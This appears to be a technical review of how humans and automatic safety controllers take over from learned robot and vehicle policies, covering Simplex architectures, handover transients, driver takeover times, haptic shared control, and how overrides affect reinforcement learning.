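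Engineers first design the backup and find a matrix P that defines an energy sᵀPs, where s is the state measured from a safe resting point. The safe region is every state with

sᵀPs ≤ 1.

This region is an ellipse in two dimensions and an ellipsoid in higher dimensions. It must lie within all the safety limits, and the backup must not increase the energy anywhere inside it. So if the backup takes control while the state is in the region, the state stays there.

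For example, suppose a cart is p metres from the centre of its track and moves at v metres per second. If P has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the region is 4p² + v² ≤ 1. The cart may stand still half a metre from the centre, or pass through the centre at 1 metre per second, but it may not move at 1 metre per second when it is half a metre from the centre.

The system then repeats these steps in every control cycle:

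1. The learned controller proposes an action, and the backup computes its own.
2. A decision module checks whether the state could leave the safe region before the next check. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes the usual method, which is to shrink the region by a margin based on how fast the state can change.
3. If the state is inside the smaller region, the system executes the learned controller's action. Otherwise it executes the backup's.
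4. Once the system is safe and stable again, the module can return control to the learned controller, as *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) explains.

If the cart's energy can rise by at most 0.1 per cycle, the module switches to the backup at 0.9. At 0.30 metres and 0.7 metres per second, the energy is 0.85, so the learned controller keeps running. At 0.35 metres and the same speed, the energy is 0.98, so the backup takes over while the cart can still recover.

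However bad the learned controller is, the cart stays inside the region, because even the worst action in one cycle can't take it out. But the proof doesn't show that the cart will finish the task, and the system could switch back and forth at the edge indefinitely. Returning control at a lower energy than the one that triggered the override, say 0.5, makes the switching less frequent.

The proof also holds only if the system starts inside the region, measures its state accurately, and moves as its model predicts, within known error bounds. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the backup and the decision module must also run correctly in every control cycle, and that the original design protects only against faults in the complex controller. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) adds an uncertainty monitor so that the architecture can also handle some physical failures.

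Engineers can meet these conditions for a cart. To meet them for a robot hand pulling a clip off a bag of bread, they would need a model of the fingers, the clip and the contact between them. They would also need to describe the safe region as an ellipsoid, and I know of no convincing way to do that.

 

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a system that keeps computing safe trajectories as it runs and can revert to the latest one at any time. This approach reduces the work needed in advance because it doesn't require a verified backup.

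The proof no longer holds if a person replaces the backup controller, because a person has no matrix P and may not respond within one cycle. But a person can replace the learned controller without invalidating the proof, which assumes nothing about that controller. The same backup could therefore protect a machine whether the policy, an operator, or any blend of the two is controlling it.

### What happens at the handover

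Even a single switch can cause trouble if the new controller's first command is far from the old controller's last one. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Hand-in-the-Loop* on a pair of robot arms with many-jointed hands, which an operator controlled with gloves. If the robot is gripping a drill while the operator's hand is open, a direct takeover sends the robot a command to open its hand. They call the result a "gesture jump".

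Their solution is to copy the change in the operator's hand position since takeover, not the absolute position, so the robot's hand stays still until the operator moves. They compared this with direct switching on two tasks, with 30 takeovers per method on each. Direct switching often made the robot drop a tool or release the drill's trigger, while the relative method kept a stable grasp in nearly all cases. The relative method reduced the jump in the hand command by 99.8% on the bread-clip task and by about 99% on the drill task.

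*ROVE* (2026), a study of humanoid robots, cites this work as evidence that mismatch at takeover also worsens performance afterwards. The dropped tools support that directly. Li and colleagues' other results are less relevant because those trials began with the operator already in control, so they measure how good each interface is rather than the effect of a jump. In ten trials of picking up and placing parts, the relative method had one failed grasp and took 42.8 seconds on average, compared with eight failed grasps and 52.9 seconds for direct control. On the drill task, however, operators pressed the trigger successfully in all ten trials with direct control, compared with eight of ten with the relative method.

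Control engineers call a handover without a jump *bumpless transfer*. One way to achieve it is to start from the old command and let the difference fade:

command = new + (old − new at takeover) × e^(−t/T)

Suppose the policy is steering 10° left (−10°), the person is steering 20° right (+20°), and T is half a second. The command moves gradually from −10° to about +9° in the first half second, instead of jumping by 30° at once. But the vehicle keeps steering left for the first 0.2 seconds. This delay is fine for a gentle correction but dangerous if there is a pedestrian on the left, so an emergency takeover may need to switch to the person's command immediately.

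Another option is to align the operator's pose with the robot's before switching control, which suits robots that can safely stand still but not a car on a motorway. In *ROVE*, the supervisor pauses the policy while the operator, wearing a headset, matches the robot's pose, and a filter then smooths the remaining difference. *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026) also aligns the poses first, then blends the hand commands for two seconds.

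A takeover can still be rough if the command is smooth. *ROVE* reports that even highly skilled operators often hesitate, pull the robot's hand back or spend time adapting to its position. They also tend to start from a state close to failure. Operators are therefore likely to perform worst just after taking over, when the system most needs stable control.

Handing control back to the policy can cause the same jump, and it can cause other problems too. Many conventional controllers add up past errors to remove a persistent offset. If a controller keeps adding up errors while the person is in charge, it builds up a large correction and applies it as soon as it regains control. A policy that plans several actions at a time can have a similar problem if it resumes a plan from before the takeover. Engineers can fix both problems by resetting the controller when it regains control.

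Resetting doesn't help if the person leaves the system in a state that the policy can't handle, as pushes on the arm seem to have done in the toy-kitchen experiment. Handing back control in such a state may lead to another failure and another takeover, so one badly timed handback can start repeated switching.

### The effect of delay

A remote operator sees the system as it was a moment ago, and her command arrives a moment later. Suppose she pushes an error x back toward zero at a rate of k times its size, but the total delay is d seconds. The error then changes at a rate of −k × x(t − d), and settles only if

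k × d < π/2 ≈ 1.57.

With k at 2 per second, she can tolerate a delay of up to 0.79 seconds. If she corrects twice as sharply, the limit falls to 0.39 seconds. Past the limit, too much of each correction arrives after the error has changed sign and adds to the next swing. An operator can compensate with gentler corrections, but the system then takes longer to recover.

Delay can also affect the switch itself. In Branicky's example, the good assignment of controllers shrinks the state by 70% every quarter turn. If every switch takes effect 0.05 seconds late, each controller acts one quadrant too late, which produces the bad assignment, and the state grows threefold instead. Vu and Morgansen, in *Stability of Feedback Switched Systems with State and Switching Delays*, give conditions for stability under both kinds of delay. The conditions include upper limits on the delays and a lower limit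 on the average time between switches.

Advice about a route or target largely avoids this problem, because the onboard controller still makes the fast corrections. Late advice can still be wrong, but it doesn't put the network delay inside the steering loop.

### Does blending avoid these problems?

Blending can remove the jump by changing the authority weight λ gradually. Cao and colleagues, who use an automatic safe controller in place of a person, derive the smallest weight that keeps the risk of an unsafe action below a chosen level:

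λ = (zσ − m) / (M − m + zσ)

Here m is the average safety margin of the policy's actions, σ is how much that margin varies, M is the margin of the safe action, and z depends on the acceptable risk. If m and σ are both 0.1, M is 0.5 and the acceptable risk is 1%, then z is about 2.33 and λ is 0.21, so the safe controller gets about a fifth of the control. Its share rises as the policy's average margin shrinks. The formula assumes that safety changes roughly linearly between the two actions, which is not true in cases like the post in the previous section.

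Blending doesn't guarantee stability either. Two controllers with matrices [[−1, 4], [0, −1]] and [[−1, 0], [4, −1]] are each stable, but their equal mix is [[−1, 2], [2, −1]], under which a state with x₁ = x₂ doubles every 0.7 seconds. Two unstable systems can also have a stable mix, as Shorten and colleagues discuss.

In Branicky's example, every *fixed* mix is stable, but varying the mix can cause the same instability as switching. If λ alternates between 0.25 and 0.75 in the same pattern as the bad switching, the state still grows by about 50% every quarter turn, even though neither controller ever has full control. A common Lyapunov function would rule out both kinds of instability, at least when the blended motion is the weighted average of the two motions, because an average of two motions that each reduce the energy also reduces it.

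The person and the policy can also work against each other without making the system unstable. Suppose each has half the control, and the policy steers toward a position of −1 while the person wants +1. To get the system to +1, she has to aim for +3, because 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 3 = 1. If the policy then starts steering toward +1 too, the combined target jumps to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, and the system overshoots until she eases off. This kind of opposition may partly explain the slow response that Smith and colleagues measured under a fixed equal mix.

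Li and colleagues' system offers both options. For small corrections, it adds the operator's wrist movements to the policy's arm command, and the addition fades when her hand stops, so no offset builds up. For serious errors, she can take over fully. This division seems sensible because a small correction rarely opposes the policy for long, whereas blending during a serious error would combine opposing commands from the operator and the policy.

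## How well do people judge when to intervene and what to do?

People are fairly good at noticing that a robot is stuck, but their interventions are often only slightly better than what the robot would have done. They do worse when they rarely need to intervene, because their attention drifts and their skills fade. The evidence on stuck robots comes from short sessions with learned policies, while most of the evidence on rare interventions comes from conventional automation in factories, aircraft and cars.

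### When people step in

Teegavarapu and colleagues, at the University of Washington and Toyota Research Institute, studied this question with eight participants who were already familiar with controlling robots remotely. Each participant supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks while it was still learning them. They watched two camera views and took over with a SpaceMouse, a knob that moves the robot's hand when pushed. The 24 runs produced about 2,000 attempts and 200,000 recorded steps, with people controlling the arm for about 40,000 of them.

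To find out what prompted takeovers, the researchers measured how well the robot was doing at each moment. For each task, they trained a separate reference policy and a value function V, which is higher in states from which that policy would succeed sooner. V had usually levelled off or fallen before a takeover, which is the stalled progress described in the first section.

The researchers turned this into a formula:

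probability of intervening = α if V(now) − V(k steps ago) < δ, and β otherwise

Here k is how many steps back the person looks, and δ is the least progress that satisfies her. She steps in with probability α when progress falls short of δ and with a lower probability, β, when it doesn't. Suppose V is 0.99 raised to the power of the number of steps left. A robot that takes 20 steps to go from 100 steps away to 80 steps away raises V from 0.37 to 0.45. A robot that hovers over the object for 20 steps doesn't raise V. If k is 20 and δ is 0.02, the person is more likely to step in when the robot hovers.

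The formula describes a general tendency much better than it predicts individual decisions. On held-out data, it predicted 60.6% of human interventions, compared with 44.9% for a rule based on single bad actions. But only 17.5% of the interventions it predicted actually happened, compared with 11.4% for the single-action rule and 8.4% for random guessing. As described in the first section, the formula also matched the human ranking of learning algorithms, but that ranking came from only four people and two tasks.

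The study has limits besides its small sample and use of simulation. Teegavarapu and colleagues write that participants intervened when they judged the robot was failing or making too little progress. If the instructions used similar words, they may have encouraged the pattern the researchers found.

Korkmaz and Bıyık, in *MILE*, offer a different formula, in which people weigh the benefit of stepping in against the effort:

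probability of intervening = Φ(value of own action − expected value of robot's action − c)

The function Φ converts any number into a probability, so that 0 becomes 50%, 1 becomes 84% and −1 becomes 16%. The effort of intervening is c. The robot's action has an *expected* value because the person must decide before she sees it. Suppose a robot is moving quickly toward a jar at the edge of a kitchen counter, and c is 2. If the jar is glass, stepping in might be worth 3, and the person intervenes with 84% probability. If it's plastic, stepping in might be worth 1, and the probability falls to 16%.

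In a test of this model, ten people supervised a real robot arm that had to fit a block through a hole, and they intervened about 30–40% of the time. The model predicted their interventions better than a neural network did, and better than always guessing that they wouldn't intervene. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that the model considers only the current state, so it doesn't account for people who wait to see whether the robot will fail in a recoverable way.

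The two formulas may be compatible. When a robot has hovered for several seconds, the person has reason to expect little from its next action, which also raises the probability in Korkmaz and Bıyık's formula. Teegavarapu and colleagues didn't test that formula directly, because the single-action rule they tested came from another paper.

Waiting for a stall before intervening is sensible when a robot is fumbling with a can, because a few lost seconds do little harm, but it would be a bad strategy for a car heading toward a pedestrian, where V might look fine until just before the collision.

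### How good the corrections are

Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people chose worse actions, on average, when correcting a robot than when demonstrating a whole task. They scored each action by dividing the number of steps the robot would need to finish after that action by the number it would need after the best action, so the best action scores 1 and higher scores are worse. Actions averaged 1.91 in demonstrations and 3.16 in corrections. If the best action would leave the robot 20 steps from finishing, a correction with the average score would leave it about 63 steps away.

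The person's action was better than the robot's own in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the participant, so the least accurate participant did little better than chance. In 83.0% of the stretches when a person had control, the robot approached the goal more slowly than it would have under the reference policy, and in 30.1% it moved farther from the goal.

These figures may make people look worse than they are, because the scores depend on a reference policy that does each task in a particular way. If that policy grasps an object from the left, a person who moves to the right will appear to lose ground, even if her grasp would work just as well. Similarly, when participants helped to train policies, the final policy's actions scored higher than the human actions in the same states, although both had success rates of about 70–80%. The researchers think the people and the policy were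 using different solutions, which is why their own learning method treats corrections as hints about where to explore. A correction also has to start from wherever the robot got stuck, which is often an awkward place.

Mediocre corrections can still be very useful. In Zhou and colleagues' tests on a real arm, people succeeded far more often when they could take over from the policy than when they controlled the arm entirely by themselves. The person may only need to get the robot out of trouble, and the policy can then do the rest.

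### Letting software decide when to switch

If people's timing is imperfect, software could decide when to switch between the policy and a person, and leave the corrections to the person. In *AutoIntervene*, Tang and Zhi (2026) built a gate that does this for two-armed robots whose policies plan about three seconds of motion at a time.

The gate stores the policy's training data as entries that each pair a set of camera images with the motion that followed. Five times a second, it compares the current images and the policy's planned motion with these entries and computes two scores. One measures how closely the scene matches in every camera view. The other measures how far the planned motion of either arm departs from the motions in similar scenes. If either score is unacceptable in two checks in a row, the gate passes control to the operator.

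During a correction, the policy keeps planning in the background, and the gate checks whether its plans are acceptable again. For this check, the gate searches its memory of the whole task, because the operator may have finished a step or gone back to an earlier one. While the policy is in control, the gate searches only the current part of the task and what comes next, to avoid confusing similar scenes from different stages.

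The policy must also meet a stricter threshold to regain control than to keep it. Tang and Zhi set the thresholds using six successful demonstrations held out of training. On each score, the threshold for keeping control rejects about 5% of the moments in those demonstrations, and the threshold for regaining it rejects about 30%. This gap discourages rapid switching. A Simplex system can do this in a similar way by returning control at a lower energy than the one that triggered the override.

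The gate was tested on seven tasks, such as folding a towel and packing a box with a lid. The policy for each task started with 30 demonstrations. It then went through two rounds of corrections and retraining, with either the gate or the operator deciding when to switch. For comparison, another version of the policy learned from ten extra full demonstrations. Each policy then made 25 attempts at its task without help.

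| Training data | Average success | Extra operator time per task |
|---|---|---|
| 30 demonstrations | 30.9% | none |
| Plus 10 full demonstrations | 56.0% | 466 seconds |
| Plus corrections, operator switches | 68.6% | 180 seconds |
| Plus corrections, gate switches | 80.0% | 123 seconds |

The gate raised success by 49.1 percentage points and took about 74% less operator time than the extra demonstrations. It beat manual switching on five of the seven tasks and was one attempt behind on each of the other two.

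Tang and Zhi think manual switching did worse partly because operators handed back control too late. In each round, a third of the training examples came from the new corrections. Suppose an operator takes four seconds to rescue a failed grasp. If she hands back control at once, that whole third shows the rescue. If she continues for another eight seconds, doing things the policy could already do, only a third of the new examples show the rescue, or about 11% of all the training examples. The other eight seconds show correct actions but teach the policy little. This explanation is plausible, but Tang and Zhi didn't test it separately, for example by trimming the ends of the manual corrections. The gate may also have started corrections at better moments.

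They also compared their gate with two older ones on a lid-opening task. In ten trials they moved the box by 5 centimetres so that the robot's grasp failed, and in ten others they left it in place. Their gate detected every failure, handed back control correctly every time and raised no false alarms. *LazyDAgger*, which measures disagreement between the policy's action and the operator's, detected 40% of the failures and never handed back control. *RND-DAgger*, which measures how unfamiliar the situation is, detected 80% but raised false alarms in 90% of the normal trials. The differences are large, but they come from one task and one kind of disturbance.

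In another test, the researchers lowered the target object so that the robot kept missing it, although the scene looked nearly the same. The gate caught every case because it moved forward through its memory of the task as the robot repeated the grasp, and eventually ran out of entries to compare. Without this forward movement, it caught only 30%. So this gate could also detect stalled progress, as people do.

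*AutoIntervene* still relies on a person for every correction. The gate in *UniIntervene++* can call on automatic help instead. It chooses between the learning policy, a controller that steers back toward a successful demonstration, and a task-specific program that plans movements from the estimated positions of objects. It learns by trial and error how much reward follows each choice, with penalties for using help and taking a long time. A person can still take over for safety.

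A gate like this could keep choosing the program long after the policy has improved, because it has no recent evidence about the policy. To prevent this, the system periodically runs the policy without help. The policy passes if the robot keeps up with a demonstration and stays close to the demonstrated path. The system lengthens these periods after several passes in a row and shortens them after a serious deviation. On one task, in which the robot moved a ring, the policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% during training, while its success rate without help rose from zero to 88%.

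Across five tasks on a real robot, policies trained with *UniIntervene++* succeeded in 89.67% of attempts, and people controlled the robot for 0.77% of the training steps. With *HIL-SERL*, in which a person makes all the corrections, policies succeeded in 83.67% of attempts, and people controlled the robot for 54.03% of the training steps. The robot in *UniIntervene++* still had help for 56.04% of the training steps, but nearly all of it came from two automatic controllers.

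The program also seems to have mattered more than the gate's choices. On two of the tasks, the full system succeeded 88% and 85% of the time, and removing the program reduced success to zero. When the gate chose among the three controllers at random, with fixed odds, success was still 75% and 80%. The 0.77% figure therefore leaves out the important work of preparing a suitable program for each new task.

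### When interventions are rare

As a policy improves, its supervisor has less to do, which can make them worse at the job. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) made this argument about industrial control rooms, with some examples from aircraft. She discussed conventional automation, but her argument should apply to learned policies too, since it depends on what the supervisor does all day, not how the controller works.

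Bainbridge's main point is that physical skills fade without practice, especially the sense of how strongly to act and when. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few well-judged actions, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. An expert who takes over after months of watching a screen may therefore make the process swing as a beginner would. In the delay formula from the previous section, her k is too large. She will also usually take over when something has already gone wrong, which is when the process is hardest to control.

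A second problem is that the person taking over won't know enough about what is going on. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over in a hurry has no time to do this. Watching more closely isn't realistic, because even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can monitor the process instead, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails.

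Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get so little practice. She suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, or practice on a simulator if that isn't possible.

*Shared control versus traded control in driving* (De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) reviewed the evidence on whether users of conventional automation lose manual skill. Researchers, including Endsley and Kiris (1995), often discuss this loss, but few experiments have measured it. One study found that short-haul pilots flew better by hand than long-haul pilots, who land less often. However, the two groups flew different aircraft, and the long-haul pilots may never have had as much practice.

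A 1958 laboratory experiment shows forgetting more clearly. Participants learned to keep a model aeroplane level and on course, then stopped practising for up to two years. Those who stopped for one or two years were noticeably worse when they returned, but recovered in about 15 minutes. Needing that time to recover is much less of a problem for a pilot who can book time in a simulator than for a driver who has to take over in seconds.

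De Winter and colleagues also discuss how automation can reduce *situation awareness*, which means noticing what matters in the surroundings, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. Awareness can fall because automation makes it easier for people to stop paying attention. But some studies of automated driving found that awareness improved when drivers had a reason to stay attentive, probably because they no longer had to steer.

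### How long drivers take to respond

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and is the source of the 2.72-second average takeover time in the first section. Drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent, when they weren't holding a device or looking at something else, and when they had already done a takeover in the same experiment. They also responded faster to sounds and vibrations than to purely visual alerts. Age made no consistent difference.

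Takeovers on real roads may be faster. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 cases reported by four vehicle manufacturers. But those drivers were probably more alert than ordinary ones, since manufacturers usually employ test drivers to watch for problems.

Heavy traffic can slow drivers' responses more than a phone call does. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues cite, younger drivers took 2.58 seconds to respond in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. A phone conversation added less than 0.2 seconds in either case.

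All of these times end with the driver's first deliberate action, which researchers typically define as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake by more than 10%. A driver can do that without understanding the situation, and her steering may stay erratic for some time afterwards. In one experiment, drivers steered less erratically in the first 20 seconds if they could choose when to take over than if the car set the time.

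Drivers also respond quickly but badly when they have little warning, and take longer but drive better when they have more. Extra warning eventually stops helping, and drivers may dismiss a very early request to take over as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues therefore suggest that a car should predict how long its driver will need and add a safety margin. A fixed warning time based on the average would be too short for slower drivers.

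### Sharing the steering wheel

Letting the driver and the automation steer at the same time can avoid sudden handovers. In *haptic shared control*, a motor turns the steering wheel toward the automation's target angle while the driver holds it. She feels the motor's force and can either relax and let it steer or tighten her grip and resist.

In a simple model of this, the driver's arms and the motor are two springs that pull the wheel toward different angles. The wheel settles at a blend of the two angles, with

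λ = driver's stiffness / (driver's stiffness + motor's stiffness).

Suppose the motor pulls the wheel toward 10° left (−10°) and the driver pulls it toward 20° right (+20°). If they are equally stiff, the driver's share of control, λ, is 0.5 and the wheel settles at +5°. If she tenses her arms until they are three times as stiff as the motor, λ rises to 0.75 and the wheel moves to +12.5°. She can therefore change her share of control at any moment without pressing a button.

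*Who's the Boss?* (Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2020) compared haptic control with two kinds of complete handover. Eleven people steered a simulated vehicle around obstacles at 10 metres per second. In each run, the researchers hid two of the ten obstacles from the driver and another two from the automation, a conventional controller that planned ahead using a model of the vehicle. In one kind of handover, the driver took control by pressing a button. In the other, the automation took control when it predicted a collision.

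Sharing control led to fewer collisions with hidden obstacles than leaving control to the driver or the automation alone, but it sometimes caused collisions with obstacles that neither had missed. The button worked worst when the automation missed an obstacle, and automatic takeover worked worst when the driver missed one. Haptic control gave the best results overall. But each run lasted only about 90 seconds, and the drivers knew that some obstacles would be hidden, so the experiment couldn't measure what happens after an hour of uneventful driving.

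De Winter and colleagues disagree about how much haptic control helps, and wrote their paper as a debate. Abbink argues for haptic control, de Winter argues for complete handover, and Petermeijer then tries to reconcile the two positions.

In ordinary driving, the measured benefits of haptic control are modest. It reduced the average distance from the lane centre from 8.7 to 7.4 centimetres on a narrow simulated road, and from 23 to about 15 centimetres on a wider road. De Winter points out that conventional automation already keeps to a lane better than people do, so better lane-keeping is a weak reason to keep a person involved.

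The evidence on workload is mixed. Abbink expects haptic control to keep workload steady because the driver always has something to do. De Winter replies that Volvo's Pilot Assist, a commercial system of this kind, needs status lights and reminders to hold the wheel, which add to workload compared with manual driving.

Conflict is a more serious drawback. If the driver wants to change lanes while the automation is steering to stay in the current one, she has to push against the motor. Petermeijer describes a test-track experiment in which the same steering software guided a car uncomfortably close to a parked one. With complete handover, drivers switched the automation off by taking over. With haptic control, they steered away against the motor's resistance while the automation stayed on. They preferred haptic control, so a little resistance may be less annoying than losing the support.

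Haptic control has its clearest advantage when the support suddenly disappears. In a 2008 simulator experiment, the automation failed without warning just before a curve. The drivers with haptic control stayed in their lane, while everyone relying on full automation left the road. De Winter objects that a complete failure at the worst possible moment is rare. This is a reasonable point about frequency, but supervisors are supposed to help with exactly this kind of unnoticed failure.

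Emergencies can favour the opposite design. De Winter describes another simulator experiment where the automation steered around a pedestrian. With haptic control, some drivers interfered and hit the pedestrian even though the automation was working correctly. From these results, he estimates that if the automation steered correctly 99% of the time and dangerously the other 1%, 1,000 emergencies would result in 10 collisions with full automation, 55 with strong haptic guidance and 228 with weak guidance. The estimate depends on that assumed reliability, although he calculates that full automation would still result in the fewest collisions at 75%.

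Petermeijer hypothesizes that the better design depends on how predictable the surroundings are. He expects complete handover to suit simple environments, such as motorways, where the car can usually give plenty of warning, and haptic control to suit moderately complex ones, where the automation may fail at any time and the driver has to be ready. Few studies have compared the two designs using the same software.

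### How operators adapt

Support can change people's behaviour in ways that cancel some of its benefits. In one simulator study that de Winter and colleagues cite, people drove at 113.3 km/h on average with haptic steering support and 105.7 km/h without it. Weakening the support at high speeds could prevent this. In another study, drivers braked later in a takeover if the automation had always been right than if it had been right half the time, perhaps because they expected it to deal with the problem.

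Haptic support might also erode skill. Abbink expects it to preserve skill because the driver never stops steering. But studies of movement learning have found that physically guiding people's movements doesn't help them learn, and may hinder them. Nobody seems to have followed drivers long enough to find out whether haptic control or complete handover erodes skill more.

Long-term evidence is scarce elsewhere too. In *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, Moghaddam and Alipour (2026) reviewed 50 works on collaboration between people and AI systems. Only 11 observed people beyond a single episode, and only seven involved the person and the system adapting to each other. They also cite evidence that people systematically lack the self-knowledge to delegate well.

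Supervisors may find it harder to adapt to learned policies, because retraining can change a policy's behavior just as they have got used to it. Tang and Zhi recalculate their gate's thresholds after every round of training, and a human supervisor presumably needs to update her expectations as well. To help with this, Korkmaz and Bıyık showed participants three of the robot's attempts before the first intervention and, in their longer experiment, the new policy after every round of training.

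## Why can overriding a policy disrupt its learning?

Overriding a policy can disrupt its learning because what happens next depends on the replacement action. The policy gets little information about how to improve the action it chose, and the critic may credit that action with results it didn't produce. In some experiments, though, policies learned faster with overrides than without them. Most of the evidence comes from overrides by automatic safety controllers, not people.

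### The missing learning signal

An actor-critic method improves a policy by multiplying two quantities. One is how much the critic's estimate of future reward would change if the executed action changed slightly. The other is how much the executed action would change if a policy parameter changed slightly. Suppose the estimated reward for controlling a cart rises by 3 points for each extra newton of force to the left, and raising a parameter by one unit adds 2 newtons. The product is 6, which is positive, so training raises the parameter.

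During a hard override, changing the parameter has no effect on the executed action. The product is then zero, so training doesn't change the parameter, even if another action would have been much better. Cao and colleagues describe this as blocking the gradient, the signal that determines which way training adjusts the policy. If the policy kept 75% of the control (λ = 0.25), the product would be 4.5.

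A common workaround is to treat the override as part of the environment. The learner then treats the intended action as the cause of whatever happened, and the signal can reach the policy again. But in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) describe a further problem they call *action aliasing*, where many intended actions lead to the same executed action.

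Suppose a safety filter caps a robot's speed at 1 metre per second. Whether the policy outputs 1.2, 2 or 5, the robot moves at 1 and gets the same reward, so an accurate critic gives all three the same value. If the best speed is 0.8, a policy that outputs 5 gets no signal to move toward 2, even though 2 is closer to the best speed. Markgraf and colleagues point out that an inaccurate critic can help here. The critic's values should be flat above the cap, but a neural network may blur the edge of that flat region, which leaves a slope that guides the policy back toward lower speeds.

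A full takeover loses more information than a speed cap. The cap leaves the robot's direction to the policy, so the critic can still learn which directions are better. After a takeover, neither the policy's intended speed nor its intended direction affects what the robot does. However, the policy can still learn from the steps before the takeover, when its actions helped determine whether one would happen.

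### Which action should the learner record?

After an override, the learner has one outcome and two actions that it could pair with it. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares four ways to handle this. If the policy intended 5 metres per second and the filter executed 1, the learner can record:

- 5, with the reward that followed
- 5, with that reward minus a penalty for triggering the filter
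- 1, with the reward that followed
- both the penalised 5 and the unpenalised 1, as separate entries.

Recording the executed action seems most accurate. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends it for training the critic, which would otherwise link outcomes to actions the system never took. But the critic then has no data about a speed of 5, and its estimate for that speed may be much too high, so the policy may keep outputting 5. *Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning* (2026) warns about such overestimates for robots that learn from human corrections, which may be very different from the policy's own actions.

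On-policy methods assume that their data came from the current policy, which is a separate reason to record the intended action. *FAITH* (2026), for example, trains a policy through a safety filter, using the probabilities of the intended actions and the rewards that followed the filtered actions.

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* tested the four options in simulations of a pendulum and a drone, with five learning algorithms and ten runs of each. On the drone, recording the intended action with a penalty gave the highest average reward and the fewest interventions, whether the filter replaced an unsafe action with the nearest safe one or a random safe one.

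Recording the executed action helped when the filter chose the nearest safe action, but hurt when it substituted a random one. The paper suggests that the random actions were too unlike anything the policy would have done. The effect was clearest with PPO, an on-policy method. A human takeover also tends to change the action a lot, so it may cause the same problem, although a person's actions are presumably more useful than random ones.

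### How the critic goes wrong

Hard switching can make two nearly identical states lead to very different outcomes. For example, the policy may push a cart to the right just inside the safety threshold, while the safety controller pushes it to the left just outside. Neural networks fit gradual changes more easily than such jumps. An error at the threshold can also spread to other states, because the critic learns partly from its own estimate of the next state's value.

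Cao and colleagues found that the critic's error grew steadily under hard switching until training began to diverge. They attribute this to sudden shifts between data from the policy and data from the safety controller. That explanation is plausible, but the growing error alone doesn't show what caused it.

A successful rescue can also lead the learner to overvalue the mistake that made it necessary. Suppose a robot knocks over a cup, a person sets it upright, and the task succeeds 50 steps after the mistake. If the learner discounts future reward by 1% per step, a success worth 1 point is worth 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61, at the moment of the mistake. If the robot would have recovered by itself only one time in ten, the mistake should be valued at about 0.06. A learner that credits the success to everything before it therefore values the mistake about ten times too highly.

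*Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) measured the critic's errors in *HIL-SERL*, the method mentioned earlier in which a person makes all the corrections. On every task, the critic's estimates were too high during the early and middle parts of successful attempts that included a takeover. The estimates rose quickly at the start of training and, on the harder tasks, came down slowly. The paper attributes the overestimates to credit for the final success spreading back to the poor actions before the takeover.

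Misplaced credit may not be the whole explanation. The researchers compared the estimates with the reward that actually followed, which included the benefit of the person's help. Misplaced credit should raise the estimates to that level but not above it. Overestimates of unfamiliar actions may also have contributed.

People also add noise by intervening inconsistently. *GAINS* (2026) notes that similar actions in similar states can have different outcomes, partly because supervisors get tired. If a person rescues the cup half the time, an ordinary critic gives knocking it over about half the value of a success, which matches neither outcome. The critic in *GAINS* learns the distribution of possible outcomes instead of only their average, so it still represents the failures.

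### Dependence on being rescued

If a human always rescues a policy from its mistakes, the policy gets little experience of where they lead. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) reports that the critic in *HIL-SERL* needs the robot's own experience to estimate accurately. Intervening only when the robot had drifted far from its target didn't provide informative enough data, so limiting where the robot could move was crucial for efficient training.

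The policy may also come to rely on being corrected. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained policies to fly a simulated drone in a figure of eight. An automatic filter corrected unsafe commands during training, and each correction reduced the policy's reward in proportion to α times the correction's squared size. They tested the policies with and without the filter. The highest possible return (the total reward for a flight) was 250.

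| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter or penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Filter, α = 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, α = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, α = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, α = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

With a small penalty, the policies flew well with the filter and very badly without it. A larger penalty mostly fixed this but slightly reduced performance with the filter on. Even these policies broke the safety limits without the filter, despite earning good returns.

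This dependence matters less when the rescuer is a filter that stays on permanently than when it is a person who hopes to supervise less as the policy improves.

### Replacing the switch with a blend

Cao and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of hard switching with a gradual blend. An automatic safety controller did the intervening under both. Their method, *AutoSafe*, mixes its action with the policy's using this weight:

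λ = (exp(p(1 − m)) − 1) / (exp(p) − 1)

Here m is the safety margin, scaled to be 1 when the system is clearly safe and 0 at the edge of the safe region. The system learns p along with the policy, and p controls how late the safety controller's share rises. When m is 0.5, λ is about 0.38 if p is 1 and 0.08 if p is 5. This rule replaces the formula in the section on switching because, while the system is still learning, it can't reliably estimate how much the margin varies.

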